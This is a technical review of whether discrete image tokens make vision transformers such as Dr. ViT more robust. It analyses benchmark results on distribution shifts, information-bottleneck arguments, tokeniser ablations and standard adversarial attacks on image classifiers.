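Distorting the training images also improves robustness and takes less compute than adding discrete tokens. Mao and colleagues' baseline already uses two such methods. RandAugment applies random edits, such as rotations and colour changes, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

Together with stronger regularisation, these methods improved most of the scores more than the tokens did. A ViT-Base trained with the older recipe scores 72.47% on ImageNet, 24.56% on ImageNet-R and 14.34% on ImageNet-Sketch, with an mCE of 88.72. The newer recipe added 13.6 points on ImageNet-R and 14.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, and lowered mCE by 35.2. Dr. ViT, which adds the discrete tokens, gained a further 6.6 points on ImageNet-R and 6.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, and lowered mCE by another 7.3. The tokens contributed more than the newer recipe only on Stylized-ImageNet,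 where they added 9.0 points compared with 4.5.

Mao and colleagues also tried other combinations of augmentations on the plain transformer. The best replaced Mixup with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. This model scores higher than Dr. ViT on ImageNet (79.63% against 79.48%) and ImageNet-A (18.80% against 17.20%), and the same on ImageNet-V2. Dr. ViT scores higher on the other five sets, by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R and 8.4 on Stylized-ImageNet. Mao and colleagues did not try CutMix on Dr. ViT, so we don't know whether the gains from CutMix and discrete tokens would add up.

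Stronger augmentation can match the tokens on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix, which chains together simple edits, with their own DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network built to copy or enlarge images. Random damage to that network's weights and internal signals produces complex distortions in the output. The combination raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. Dr. ViT, a larger model, scores 44.77%, although its discrete-only version reaches 48.82%. On ImageNet-C, Dr. ViT is well ahead, with an mCE of 46.2 against the ResNet-50's 53.6.

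Augmentation of this kind falls short on the same test sets as discrete tokens. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 10.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but that DeepAugment gave none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

Taori and colleagues concluded that most methods for improving robustness do little for natural shifts, and that only more training data helps broadly, though unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that ImageNet-R contains real images and that augmentation clearly helps on it. But when they tested augmentation on photographs of shopfronts from a country missing from the training data, error rates roughly doubled with every method. Both sets of results make sense if augmentation mainly helps with changes in texture and fine detail. Dr. ViT's results are also consistent with this explanation.

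### Where the changes are small

The test images in ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A are not altered copies of other images, so there is no original whose tokens could stay the same. Stylized-ImageNet starts from existing photographs but replaces their textures entirely.

ImageNet-C pairs each damaged image with an original. Most of its corruptions, such as fog or a change of contrast, alter large areas of the image. Pixelation, JPEG compression and the three kinds of noise are the closest to small perturbations, because they mainly affect fine detail. The table shows Mao and colleagues' corruption errors for these five and their average over the other ten, as percentages of AlexNet's errors.

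| Corruption | ViT-B | Dr. ViT | ViT-B, 21K | Dr. ViT, 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.0 | 36.9 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Shot noise | 47.2 | 38.6 | 48.3 | 30.6 |
| Impulse noise | 44.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 29.2 |
| Pixelation | 54.0 | 45.0 | 63.1 | 39.5 |
| JPEG compression | 59.4 | 53.0 | 63.6 | 43.2 |
| Average of the other ten | 54.2 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 40.8 |

Shot noise imitates the randomness of light in a dim scene, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values. (The individual figures for the first ViT-B average 52.7, not the 53.51 in the main results, a discrepancy that Mao and colleagues don't explain.)

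With training on ImageNet alone, discrete tokens improve results by an average of 7.7 points on the five fine-detail corruptions and 5.8 points on the other ten. With ImageNet-21K, the gains are 19.0 and 6.8 points. This difference between the two groups is the best evidence in the seven test sets that discrete tokens help a transformer tolerate fine-grained changes.

Some of the 19 points may reflect a weakness in the baseline. The pretrained ViT-B does worse than the ImageNet-only one on all five of these corruptions, although it does better on most of the others. Resolution is a likely cause, because among models trained on ImageNet alone, moving from 224 to 384 pixels worsened the plain transformer's mCE from 53.5 to 59.0, while Dr. ViT's stayed at 46. The tokens may protect against a problem that higher resolution creates, which is still useful.

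In Geng and colleagues' tests, most VQGAN tokens changed under moderate noise, so the improvement probably does not come from tokens staying the same. It may instead come from the new tokens resembling the originals, or from the transformer learning to rely less on any single patch.

A more direct test of the invariance argument already existed. Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly. In the noise sequences, the first frame $x_1$ is the clean image and each later frame $x_j$ is a copy with faint noise. The score is the flip probability,

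$$\text{FP}=P\big(f(x_j)\neq f(x_1)\big),\qquad j>1,$$

which is the chance that the noise changes the network's answer, whether or not the answer was right. If a discrete-only model's tokens stayed the same, its flip probability would be exactly zero. Mao and colleagues did not include ImageNet-P among their tests.

None of these benchmarks, including ImageNet-P, uses an optimised attack, and a model can do well on them without resisting one. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions considerably more stable under the everyday perturbations in ImageNet-P. Dr. ViT's good scores on noisy images therefore don't show that it resists attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues test discrete tokenisers with optimised perturbations at radii of 2/255 and 4/255, which is a much closer test of the invariance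 argument.

### A second baseline and newer models

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), whose lead author is not the Mao who led Dr. ViT, trained their own plain ViT-Base with a similar recipe in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. It scored close to the original baseline on most sets, with 79.91% on ImageNet, 39.46% on ImageNet-R, 29.16% on ImageNet-Sketch and an mCE of 54.50. On Stylized-ImageNet, however, it scored 16.62%, compared with 10.39% for the original baseline.

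Their table also lists Dr. ViT, but its scores on the shifted sets match the original paper's to the second decimal place. They are almost certainly copied, so they don't count as a replication. Against the new baseline, Dr. ViT's lead on Stylized-ImageNet shrinks from 9.0 points to 2.8, but it keeps its leads on ImageNet-R (5.3 points), ImageNet-Sketch (5.4) and ImageNet-C (8.3).

The two teams may have used different versions of Stylized-ImageNet. Nearly all the scores in the Dr. ViT paper are whole multiples of 1/1,280. For example, 19.38% is 248 images out of 1,280. An appendix also refers to "all 1280 images in Stylized ImageNet", but the main text describes a stylised copy of the whole ImageNet test set, which would have 50,000. The new baseline's 16.62% doesn't correspond to any whole number of images out of 1,280. With a sample of 1,280, chance can't explain a gain of 9 points, but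 the headline figure of 12% comes from the set where the baseline is least certain. Burgert and colleagues' objections to images with swapped textures also make a gain on this set harder to interpret.

Training methods that keep the standard transformer input have since overtaken Dr. ViT. In the same comparison, a ViT-Base trained with Pyramid adversarial training, which perturbs training images at several scales at once, beats Dr. ViT on all six shifted sets in the table. It scores 47.30% on ImageNet-R, 36.87% on ImageNet-Sketch and 81.68% on ImageNet itself, with an mCE of 44.95. Discrete adversarial training, the team's own method, uses a tokeniser only during training and does about as well.

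Larger models with better pretraining do better still. Mao, Chen and colleagues also tested ViT-Huge pretrained with masked autoencoding, in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of images. With only pixels as input, it scores 64.12% on ImageNet-R, 49.08% on ImageNet-Sketch and 68.18% on ImageNet-A, with an mCE of 33.92. It outperforms the pretrained Dr. ViT on all four measures, but it is a much bigger network.

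Pretraining on images from the web also changes what these test sets measure. Taori and colleagues point out that web collections may include drawings and paintings, which ImageNet leaves out. Models trained on a billion Instagram images were among the best on ImageNet-R, but nobody knew how many renditions were in their training data, so a cartoon of a lighthouse may not be a distribution shift for them. A fair test today would compare a modern pretrained transformer with and without discrete tokens, on kinds of images absent from the training data of both versions. Neither team ran that experiment, and the shrinking gains with ImageNet-21K suggest that the improvement would be smaller than the original one.

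## What information do discrete tokens discard, and does the loss cause the gain?

Discrete tokens keep less than 0.2% of the bits in an image's pixel values, and most text, human faces and small objects disappear. This loss seems to cause part of Dr. ViT's gain on drawings and stylised images, because the gain shrinks as the transformer regains pixel information. But the gain also depends heavily on how the tokeniser learned what to keep, and Mao and colleagues did not run the experiment that would separate the effect of that learning from the effect of rounding.

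### Counting the bits

At 6,144 bits per patch, the pixel values of a 224 by 224 pixel image take about 1.2 million bits. A sequence of $N$ tokens from a codebook of $K$ entries can take $K^N$ different forms, so it carries at most

$$N\log_2 K$$

bits. For 196 tokens and 1,024 entries this is 1,960 bits, about one six-hundredth of the original. The version of Dr. ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K uses 576 tokens of 13 bits at its higher resolution, or 7,488 bits in place of 3.5 million.

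Both counts are upper limits. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a photograph contains much less than 1.2 million bits of independent information. A token also carries fewer than $\log_2 K$ bits if the tokeniser leaves part of the codebook unused. Fang and colleagues examined a VQGAN codebook with 16,384 entries and found only about 560 in use, which lowers the limit from 14 bits per token to 9.1.

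Pixel tokens can hold far more information than discrete tokens. The projection in ViT-Base maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers, so it loses no detail if the matrix is invertible. Even the shorter pixel token in the standard Dr. ViT has 32 coordinates. At 32 bits each, they can hold 1,024 bits, about a hundred times as many as the discrete token beside them.

### Why a narrow code might help

The theoretical case for a narrow code is the information bottleneck. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the code. The mutual information $I(Z;X)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $X$. The best code is the one that maximises

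$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each bit the code keeps. The tokeniser computes $Z$ from the image alone, so the information in $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;Y)+I(Z;X\mid Y)\le N\log_2 K.$$

The term $I(Z;X\mid Y)$ measures nuisance detail, which is the information the code carries about the image beyond its label, such as the background or the lighting. If the code keeps the information about the label, a smaller limit leaves less room for nuisance detail, and a classifier can't learn to depend on detail that the code omits.

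For Dr. ViT the limit is not very tight. Specifying one of 1,000 labels takes only about 10 bits, so the tokens could hold the label and still have room for 1,950 bits of nuisance detail.

A narrow code can also discard information the classifier needs. Suppose that every image shows a cat or a dog, on grass or on carpet, and that the code has a single bit. Training on labels would make the bit encode the animal, but training to rebuild the image would probably make it encode the background, which covers more pixels, and the classifier would then have to guess the animal. Dr. ViT's tokeniser is trained to rebuild images, and its encoder is frozen before any training on labels, so nothing in the encoder's training specifically favours the information the classifier needs.

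A quantiser can learn from labels instead. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, derive a training loss for this from the bottleneck formula. Their networks identify types of radio signal, not images. The loss for their classifier is

$$L_{\text{class}}+\beta\,\big(D_{\text{KL}}+L_{\text{commit}}+L_{\text{codebook}}\big),$$

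where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the choice of entries is from uniform, and the last two terms are those of the VQ-VAE. The encoder, codebook and classifier all learn together. In Dr. ViT, by contrast, the KL term is constant, so the only controls on the width of the code are the number of tokens and the size of the codebook.

Formal results also address how well a model with a narrow code should do on new data. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proved the first rigorous bound of this kind for representations the network learns itself. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) lets the number of codes vary with the input, and shows that a tighter average bottleneck improves the guarantee if the training loss stays the same. That condition is hard to meet, since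 a code that drops useful detail usually raises the training loss. Standard bounds of this type also assume that new images come from the same source as the training images, so they don't predict better results on sketches for a model trained on photographs.

### What the reconstructions lose

Mao and colleagues decoded Dr. ViT's tokens back into pictures and found that the tokens fail to capture text, human faces, parallel lines, and small objects or parts. Animal faces survive better than human ones, perhaps because ImageNet contains few human faces. Some of these losses may be useful. Without the maker's logo on a car's wheel, for instance, a classifier has to recognise the wheel itself. But in a photograph of small whales, the lost detail is the object the classifier has to recognise.

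In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how well tokenisers preserve text and faces. They passed 6,000 images containing 76,126 words through various tokenisers, then ran text-recognition software on the rebuilt images. A word counts as preserved only if the software reads every letter correctly, including its case, and the test includes only words that the software could read in the original. For 17,700 faces, they used a face-recognition network to score the similarity between the original and rebuilt versions, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The table gives results at 256 by 256 pixels, and its first row is for images that were shrunk to that size but not tokenised.

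| Method | Type | Words still readable | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | none | 93.02% | 0.93 |
| TiTok | discrete | 0.09% | 0.04 |
| VQGAN | discrete | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| FlexTok | discrete | 6.95% | 0.15 |
| UniTok | discrete | 44.59% | 0.35 |
| SD-XL | continuous | 34.21% | 0.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev | continuous | 75.91% | 0.76 |

VQGAN, the type of tokeniser in Dr. ViT, destroys nearly all the text in an image. But UniTok, which gives each position several indices from separate codebooks, preserves more text than the continuous encoder of the image generator SD-XL. So using a codebook does not inevitably cause heavy loss.

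The team also trained VQGAN-style tokenisers on ImageNet with and without 230,000 extra images rich in text. The extra images raised the share of readable words only from 2.96% to 3.93%. Using more bits per image helped far more. Halving the width of the region that each token covers, which quadruples the number of tokens, raised the share to 25.99% without any extra images.

Besides the number of bits, a tokeniser's design affects what information it keeps. *InsightTok* (2026) describes a tokeniser designed to preserve text and faces. Its text accuracy on the same benchmark is 28.89 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method at the same compression ratio, and its face similarity is 0.09 higher.

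A bad reconstruction doesn't prove that the tokens lack the information, because the decoder may have failed to use it. Zou and colleagues found that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what a model can learn from the tokens. They rounded the features of a vision transformer in several ways and trained a language model on the resulting indices. Indices from one codebook gave a reconstruction error of 0.027 and an average score of 51.2 on eight tests of image understanding. Indices from four codebooks that deliberately left out the coarsest part of the features gave a much higher error, 0.246, but also a higher average score, 60.7. The second set had four times as many bits per patch, which apparently mattered more than reconstruction accuracy.

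### A transformer with no pixels

Mao and colleagues' discrete-only model shows how well a classifier can perform using only the information that discrete tokens keep. The table compares it with the plain ViT-Base, first with training on ImageNet alone and then with pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

| Test set | ViT-B | Discrete only | ViT-B, 21K | Discrete only, 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73 | 78.67 | 84.20 | 83.40 |
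| ImageNet-R | 38.15 | 48.82 | 51.23 | 55.26 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.39 | 22.19 | 13.59 | 19.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.60 | 39.10 | 37.83 | 44.72 |
| ObjectNet | 28.71 | 30.27 | 44.30 | 43.92 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.34 | 66.52 | 74.54 | 72.68 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.92 | 14.77 | 46.59 | 36.64 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 53.51 | 55.21 | 49.62 | 45.86 |

On ordinary photographs, the model trained on ImageNet alone loses almost no accuracy, so most of what the tokens discard isn't needed to tell ImageNet's classes apart. The model gains 10 to 12 points on the three sets with altered styles. Results on new photographs are mixed. The largest loss is on ImageNet-A, where accuracy falls by 10 points when the model is trained on ImageNet-21K. Mao and colleagues report that objects in that set are much smaller than usual, and small objects are among the things the tokens discard, which may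 explain the drop. Restoring the pixel tokens raises accuracy from 36.64% to 44.97%, which fits this explanation.

The two models differ in a few other ways. The discrete-only ViT-B classifies from the average of the transformer's final outputs. Mao and colleagues found that training it for 800 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 could add another 0.1 to 1 point, while longer training made the other models worse. Effects of that size can't explain gains of more than 10 points on altered styles.

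The effect of losing the pixels varies with the size of the transformer. ViT-Small's accuracy drops from 75.21% to 72.42% on ImageNet but rises by 8.2 points on ImageNet-R. ViT-Tiny, the smallest version, improves on every test set, rising from 58.75% to 61.74% on ImageNet. Its transformer has only 5.8 million parameters, while the tokeniser's encoder has 23.7 million, so the encoder probably does much of the recognition that the small transformer can't.

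### Putting the pixels back

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the discrete tokens and varied the length of the pixel token beside them. At length 0, the model uses only discrete tokens. The last row shows the plain transformer, which has no discrete tokens.

| Pixel token length | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized | Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.67 | 48.82 | 22.19 | 39.10 | 14.77 | 55.21 |
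| 8 | 79.05 | 46.08 | 21.17 | 34.67 | 15.15 | 48.42 |
| 16 | 79.45 | 46.00 | 20.47 | 34.88 | 15.81 | 46.91 |
| 32 | 79.48 | 44.77 | 19.38 | 34.59 | 17.20 | 46.22 |
| 64 | 79.71 | 43.97 | 18.75 | 33.89 | 17.47 | 46.10 |
| 128 | 80.04 | 41.96 | 15.47 | 31.65 | 17.80 | 49.58 |
| Pixels only | 78.73 | 38.15 | 10.39 | 28.60 | 16.92 | 53.51 |

This is the best evidence that discarding information itself causes some of the gain. Every model but the last receives the same kind of discrete tokens, so a model with a pixel token of length 128 has all the information that the discrete-only model has, plus some pixel detail. It could in principle ignore the pixels and score just as well on stylised images, but it scores 15.47%, losing more than half of the improvement over the plain transformer. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rises from 78.67% to 80.04%. The model evidently learns to use pixel detail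 when it is available, which makes it better on photographs and worse on images whose fine detail has changed.

Discarding detail can't explain the whole gain. In the table, the model with 128 pixel coordinates has plenty of pixel detail, yet it still beats the plain transformer by 3 to 5 points on the sets with altered styles. The discrete tokens must also contribute something useful of their own.

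### The same number of bits, different results

The tokeniser's encoder may provide that contribution. Mao and colleagues trained a discrete-only model on tokens from a small encoder with 3.0 million parameters, about 13% of the usual size. The codebook still had 1,024 entries, so the tokens could still carry at most 1,960 bits per image. Replacing the small encoder with the standard one raised accuracy from 76.63% to 78.67% on ImageNet, from 35.02% to 39.10% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 10.68% to 14.77% on ImageNet-A. A larger encoder can apparently preserve more useful information within the same limit.

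The tokeniser's training data matter even more. Mao and colleagues trained two tokenisers with the same architecture and without labels, one on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet-21K, which is about eleven times larger. They then trained a discrete-only transformer on ImageNet-21K with each tokeniser.

| Test set | Plain ViT-B | Tokeniser trained on ImageNet | Tokeniser trained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
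| ImageNet | 84.20 | 83.32 | 83.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.23 | 51.56 | 55.26 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 13.59 | 14.77 | 19.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.83 | 41.10 | 44.72 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.59 | 33.51 | 36.64 |
| mCE | 49.62 | 55.31 | 45.86 |

With the tokeniser trained on ImageNet, the model barely beats the plain transformer on ImageNet-R and has a higher corruption error. With the other tokeniser, it is 4 points ahead on ImageNet-R and has a lower corruption error. Both tokenisers discard almost everything in the image, so the amount they discard can't explain the difference.

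Varying the codebook size is less informative. With the small encoder, Mao and colleagues tried 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet fell from 21.95% to 21.33% and then 20.94% as the codebook grew, which they take as a sign that coarser rounding helps there. But if the set has 1,280 images, as seems likely from the scores, the whole drop is 13 images and could easily be chance. The middle size did best on ImageNet (77.31%) and ImageNet-C (an mCE of 57.26). The eightfold increase in entries adds only 3 bits to each token, a small change in the amount of information, and the results changed little.

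Geng and colleagues varied the number of bits more widely with TokenSet. They used linear probing, which tests how well a simple linear classifier can label ImageNet photographs from the tokeniser's features. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, accuracy was 66.2% for 32 tokens, 64.9% for 64, 59.7% for 128 and 47.2% for 256. Codes with fewer bits did better, which fits the bottleneck argument. But when the team kept 128 tokens and reduced the bits by shrinking the codebook to 1,024 entries, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.8%. The limit is 384 bits for the most accurate code, 1,280 for the least accurate and 1,536 for one in between, so accuracy doesn't simply rise or fall with the bit count.

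The kind of reconstruction loss seems less important. VQGAN's perceptual loss uses a pretrained network, usually one trained on ImageNet's labels, so some label information could reach the tokens through this loss. Mao and colleagues' plain VQ-VAE has no perceptual loss, yet its discrete-only model still scores 46.22% on ImageNet-R and 23.36% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 38.15% and 10.39% for the baseline.

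### Shape, texture and position

To test their own explanation, that vague tokens push the transformer towards using shape, Mao and colleagues measured shape bias on images with swapped textures:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}.$$

If a network classifies 100 images of cats with elephant skin as "cat" 30 times, "elephant" 20 times and something else 50 times, its shape bias is 30/50, or 0.6. Answers that are neither cat nor elephant don't count, so a network can have a high shape bias and low accuracy.

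ResNet-50 scored 0.20, the plain ViT-Base 0.42, Dr. ViT 0.62 and people 0.96. Dr. ViT scored much higher than the plain ViT-Base, but Burgert and colleagues' objections to images with swapped textures apply here too.

Even if the tokens increase shape bias, this may not be why robustness improves. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* found that across many ImageNet models, higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs and did not explain generalisation as a whole. The paper allows that shape bias may help with drawings and similar images, which lack the textures of ImageNet photographs. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared models trained with different augmentations. As shape bias increased, robustness to changes of style usually improved, while robustness to noise got worse. This pattern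 matches Dr. ViT's gains on drawings but not its gains on noisy images, so shape bias is at most a partial explanation.

The second piece of evidence for shape comes from four models that Mao and colleagues retrained without position embeddings. They argue that a transformer can't use the arrangement of the parts without these embeddings.

| Model | ImageNet, with positions | Without | ImageNet-R, with positions | Without |
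|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 78.73 | 76.51 | 38.15 | 28.25 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B hybrid | 74.94 | 75.13 | 33.03 | 33.11 |
| Dr. ViT | 79.48 | 56.27 | 44.77 | 17.24 |
| Discrete only | 78.67 | 16.34 | 48.82 | 1.95 |

Without position information, the plain transformer recognises ordinary photographs almost as well, but the discrete-only model reaches only 16% accuracy. This supports the claim that individual discrete tokens carry little information about the label. If they carried more, an unordered collection of 196 of them should allow much higher accuracy.

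The position-embedding result is weaker evidence that Dr. ViT relies more on shape, because a model may be able to work out the arrangement of patches without position embeddings. Detailed pixel tokens let a network match the edges of neighbouring patches, and a convolutional network can pick up position from the padding around the image. It is easier to explain the hybrid's lack of dependence on position embeddings this way than to suppose that it makes no use of shape. Quantisation may remove these clues, leaving the discrete-only model dependent on the embeddings for information that the other models can get elsewhere.

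The model that scored 16.34% on ImageNet scored only 5.09% on ImageNet-Real, which uses the same photographs with corrected labels. Every other model in Mao and colleagues' tables scores higher on ImageNet-Real than on ImageNet, so one of these two numbers may be a mistake.

### Switching off the quantiser

To test whether discreteness itself matters, Mao and colleagues replaced the discrete tokens with continuous features from a convolutional network that had the same architecture as VQGAN's encoder. Across six feature lengths from 64 to 640, accuracy was 34.3% to 35.0% on ImageNet-R and 24.9% to 25.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, and mCE was 57.6 to 58.7. All of these results are worse than the plain transformer's, and shape bias fell to about 0.3. They conclude that discrete representations are necessary for the gain.

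That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment may have changed more than the rounding. Mao and colleagues specify the network's architecture but not whether it started from the tokeniser's trained weights or stayed frozen. If it learned from the classification labels instead, it could have learned the same fragile details as any other classifier. They also describe its output as a "global" feature, which may not correspond patch by patch to the tokens it replaced. The tokeniser's training data had a large effect in their other experiments, so a control without that training can't isolate the effect of quantisation.

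A cleaner control would freeze the trained encoder and pass its output $z_e(x)$ to the transformer instead of the nearest codebook entry. This model would differ from Dr. ViT only in skipping the rounding. If it matched Dr. ViT on drawings and sketches, the gain would come from the encoder and its training. If it did only as well as the plain transformer, the gain would come from the rounding.

*MAGE* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison for ordinary recognition. A transformer was trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, using VQGAN's features as input, and then tested by linear probing. Accuracy was 74.7% with quantised features and 49.5% without quantisation, so quantisation can matter a great deal even when the encoder stays the same. But the result may be specific to the fill-in task. Neighbouring features come from overlapping pixels, so continuous features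 can reveal what is hidden and let the transformer solve the task without learning much about the picture. This problem doesn't arise when a transformer is trained directly on labels, because it has no hidden patches to predict.

More recent comparisons show no such benefit. Zou and colleagues gave a language model the features of one vision transformer, in either continuous or rounded form, and trained each version the same way. The table shows average scores on eight tests of reading, charts, documents and general understanding.

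| Form of the features | Bits per patch | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One codebook | 14 | 51.2 |
| Two codebooks, residual | 28 | 59.8 |
| Four codebooks, residual | 56 | 63.0 |
| Eight codebooks, residual | 112 | 64.0 |
| Sixteen codebooks, residual | 224 | 64.0 |
| Sixteen codebooks, parallel | 224 | 65.3 |
| Continuous | not rounded | 64.6 |

In the residual method, each codebook rounds what the previous ones left over, so later codebooks have less to add. In Zou and colleagues' parallel method, every codebook receives a different projection of the whole feature. The rounded features do about as well as the continuous ones when there are enough bits, but with only 14 bits, the score for reading text falls from 676 to 367.

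*Cubic Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same pattern for SigLIP2, another vision model. Assigning each feature vector to one codebook entry lowered all four of its understanding scores, one of them from 59.6 to 45.6. Rounding each of the vector's 768 coordinates separately left the scores almost unchanged. At 16 levels per coordinate, the setting the paper recommends for rebuilding images from SigLIP2, this discrete code still uses 3,072 bits per patch, half as many as the raw pixels.

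Dr. ViT's tokens are discrete and carry very few bits, and these experiments separate the effects of the two properties. For ordinary understanding tasks, having too few bits hurts performance, while discreteness by itself makes little difference. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that continuous input still dominates these tasks and that discrete tokens mainly serve image generation. None of the comparisons tests drawings, sketches or corrupted images separately. If Dr. ViT's gain on altered styles comes from discarding detail, the newer tokenisers may have lost that benefit by keeping much more of the image.

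Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's radio experiments used a continuous code as a control, and the discrete code did better. They cleaned attacked signals by passing them through an autoencoder before classification. At an attack strength of 0.1, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 54% with a continuous autoencoder and over 95% with a quantised one, which kept 448 bits of a 65,536-bit signal. However, they published results for only two standard gradient attacks, and a rounding step can defeat such attacks by hiding the gradient. The task, classifying six artificial signal types, was also much simpler than recognising photographs, and an undefended network did it perfectly.

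### Invariance and the corruption score

When trained on ImageNet alone, the discrete-only model has a worse corruption error (55.21) than the plain transformer (53.51), while the combined model reaches 46.22. Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gap between the first two, which are within 0.1 points of each other on undamaged photographs. These results are evidence against the idea that tokens help because they stay the same under small changes. If that were the reason, the discrete-only model should benefit most, because it has no pixel tokens to let small changes through.

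Adding just eight pixel coordinates to the discrete-only model lowers its error from 55.21 to 48.42. Invariance can't explain this gain, because pixel tokens are not invariant. More likely, pixel tokens help because the two inputs fail in different ways. Random noise switches many discrete tokens to other entries but usually changes pixel tokens only a little, so the transformer can still use the pixel token for rough information about a patch when the discrete token is wrong.

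The discrete-only model sometimes does better than the baseline on corrupted images. With a VQ-VAE instead of a VQGAN, its error is 52.20, slightly lower than the baseline's. When trained on ImageNet-21K, its error is 45.86 against the baseline's 49.62, provided that the tokeniser was also trained on ImageNet-21K. The effect also depends on augmentation. For a ViT-Base trained with the older recipe, without the stronger augmentation, replacing pixels with discrete tokens cuts the error from 88.72 to 74.82. The stronger augmentation alone cuts it to 53.51, and replacing pixels with discrete tokens doesn't improve on that when the tokeniser is a VQGAN trained on ImageNet.

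Invariance could still have some benefit that an average over 15 corruptions hides. The discrete-only model might do better than the plain transformer on faint noise and worse on blur or fog, which change the image too much for any token to stay the same. Mao and colleagues give separate scores for each corruption only for the combined model. That model also uses pixel tokens, so we can't tell from its scores how much the discrete tokens contribute to its resistance to noise.

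## Do discrete tokens hold up when an attacker chooses the perturbation?

Discrete tokens give almost no protection against a deliberate attack, at least in the tokenisers that researchers have attacked with strong methods. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested classifiers that receive images only as tokens. These models were 67% to 99% accurate on unmodified images, but perturbations of at most 2/255 per pixel value cut their accuracy to between 0% and 3%. Published tests of Dr. ViT have used only weak attacks.

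### The little evidence on Dr. ViT

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, who built Dr. ViT, described its tokens as invariant under small perturbations but ran no optimised attack on it. Others have since credited it with more. For example, *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) cites it as having shown that discrete tokens make a vision transformer more robust to adversarial attacks.

The only figures come from a different team, Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues, who developed discrete adversarial training. They included Dr. ViT in tests using the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and DamageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images meant to transfer to networks that its makers never saw.

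| Model | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | On DamageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, older training recipe | 72.00% | 23.30% | 28.99% |
| ViT-Base, newer training recipe | 79.91% | 44.32% | 45.24% |
| Dr. ViT | 79.48% | 45.76% | 44.91% |

Dr. ViT does 1.4 points better than the comparable transformer under FGSM and 0.3 points worse on the transferred images. The newer training recipe, which does not involve discrete tokens, brought gains of 21 and 16 points respectively.

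Even the 1.4 points are hard to interpret, because the team reports neither the attack's radius nor how it handled Dr. ViT's quantiser. An attack that reused Dr. ViT's training code would not target the discrete tokens.

FGSM also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and often a loose one. It measures the slope of the loss at the original image and moves to the edge of the permitted radius in one step, as if the slope were constant. Suppose a classifier reads a single pixel, and changing that pixel by $\delta/255$ makes the correct label's lead over the wrong one $(\delta-1)(\delta-3)$. At $\delta=0$ the lead is 3, and it shrinks as $\delta$ increases. With a radius of 4/255, FGSM moves to $\delta=4$, where the lead is 3 again, so the attack fails. But at $\delta=2$ the lead is −1 and the classifier is wrong. Projected gradient descent with steps of 1/255 would reach this point on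 its second step.

In the same experiments, AdvProp, a training method that uses attacked images, raised the plain transformer's accuracy under FGSM from 44.32% to 72.38%, but its accuracy on DamageNet only from 45.24% to 45.48%. AdvProp may protect against small direct perturbations but not against DamageNet's, or the network may have learned to defeat one-step attacks in particular. We can't determine which from an FGSM score.

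Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues recognised this limit and also tested their own method with AutoAttack, on 5,000 images at radii of 1/255 or less. They did not include Dr. ViT in that test.

### An attack on the encoder alone

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of attacks on discrete image tokenisers. Their main attack ignores the tokens and goes for the embeddings. Let $h_i(x)$ be the encoder's $i$-th output before rounding, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. The attacker looks for the perturbation that moves these outputs as far as possible:

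$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The quantiser doesn't appear in this formula. The encoder is an ordinary differentiable network, so the attacker can compute an exact gradient, without the gradient masking that protected thermometer encoding in its first tests. If the embeddings move far enough, they leave their quantisation cells and the tokens change.

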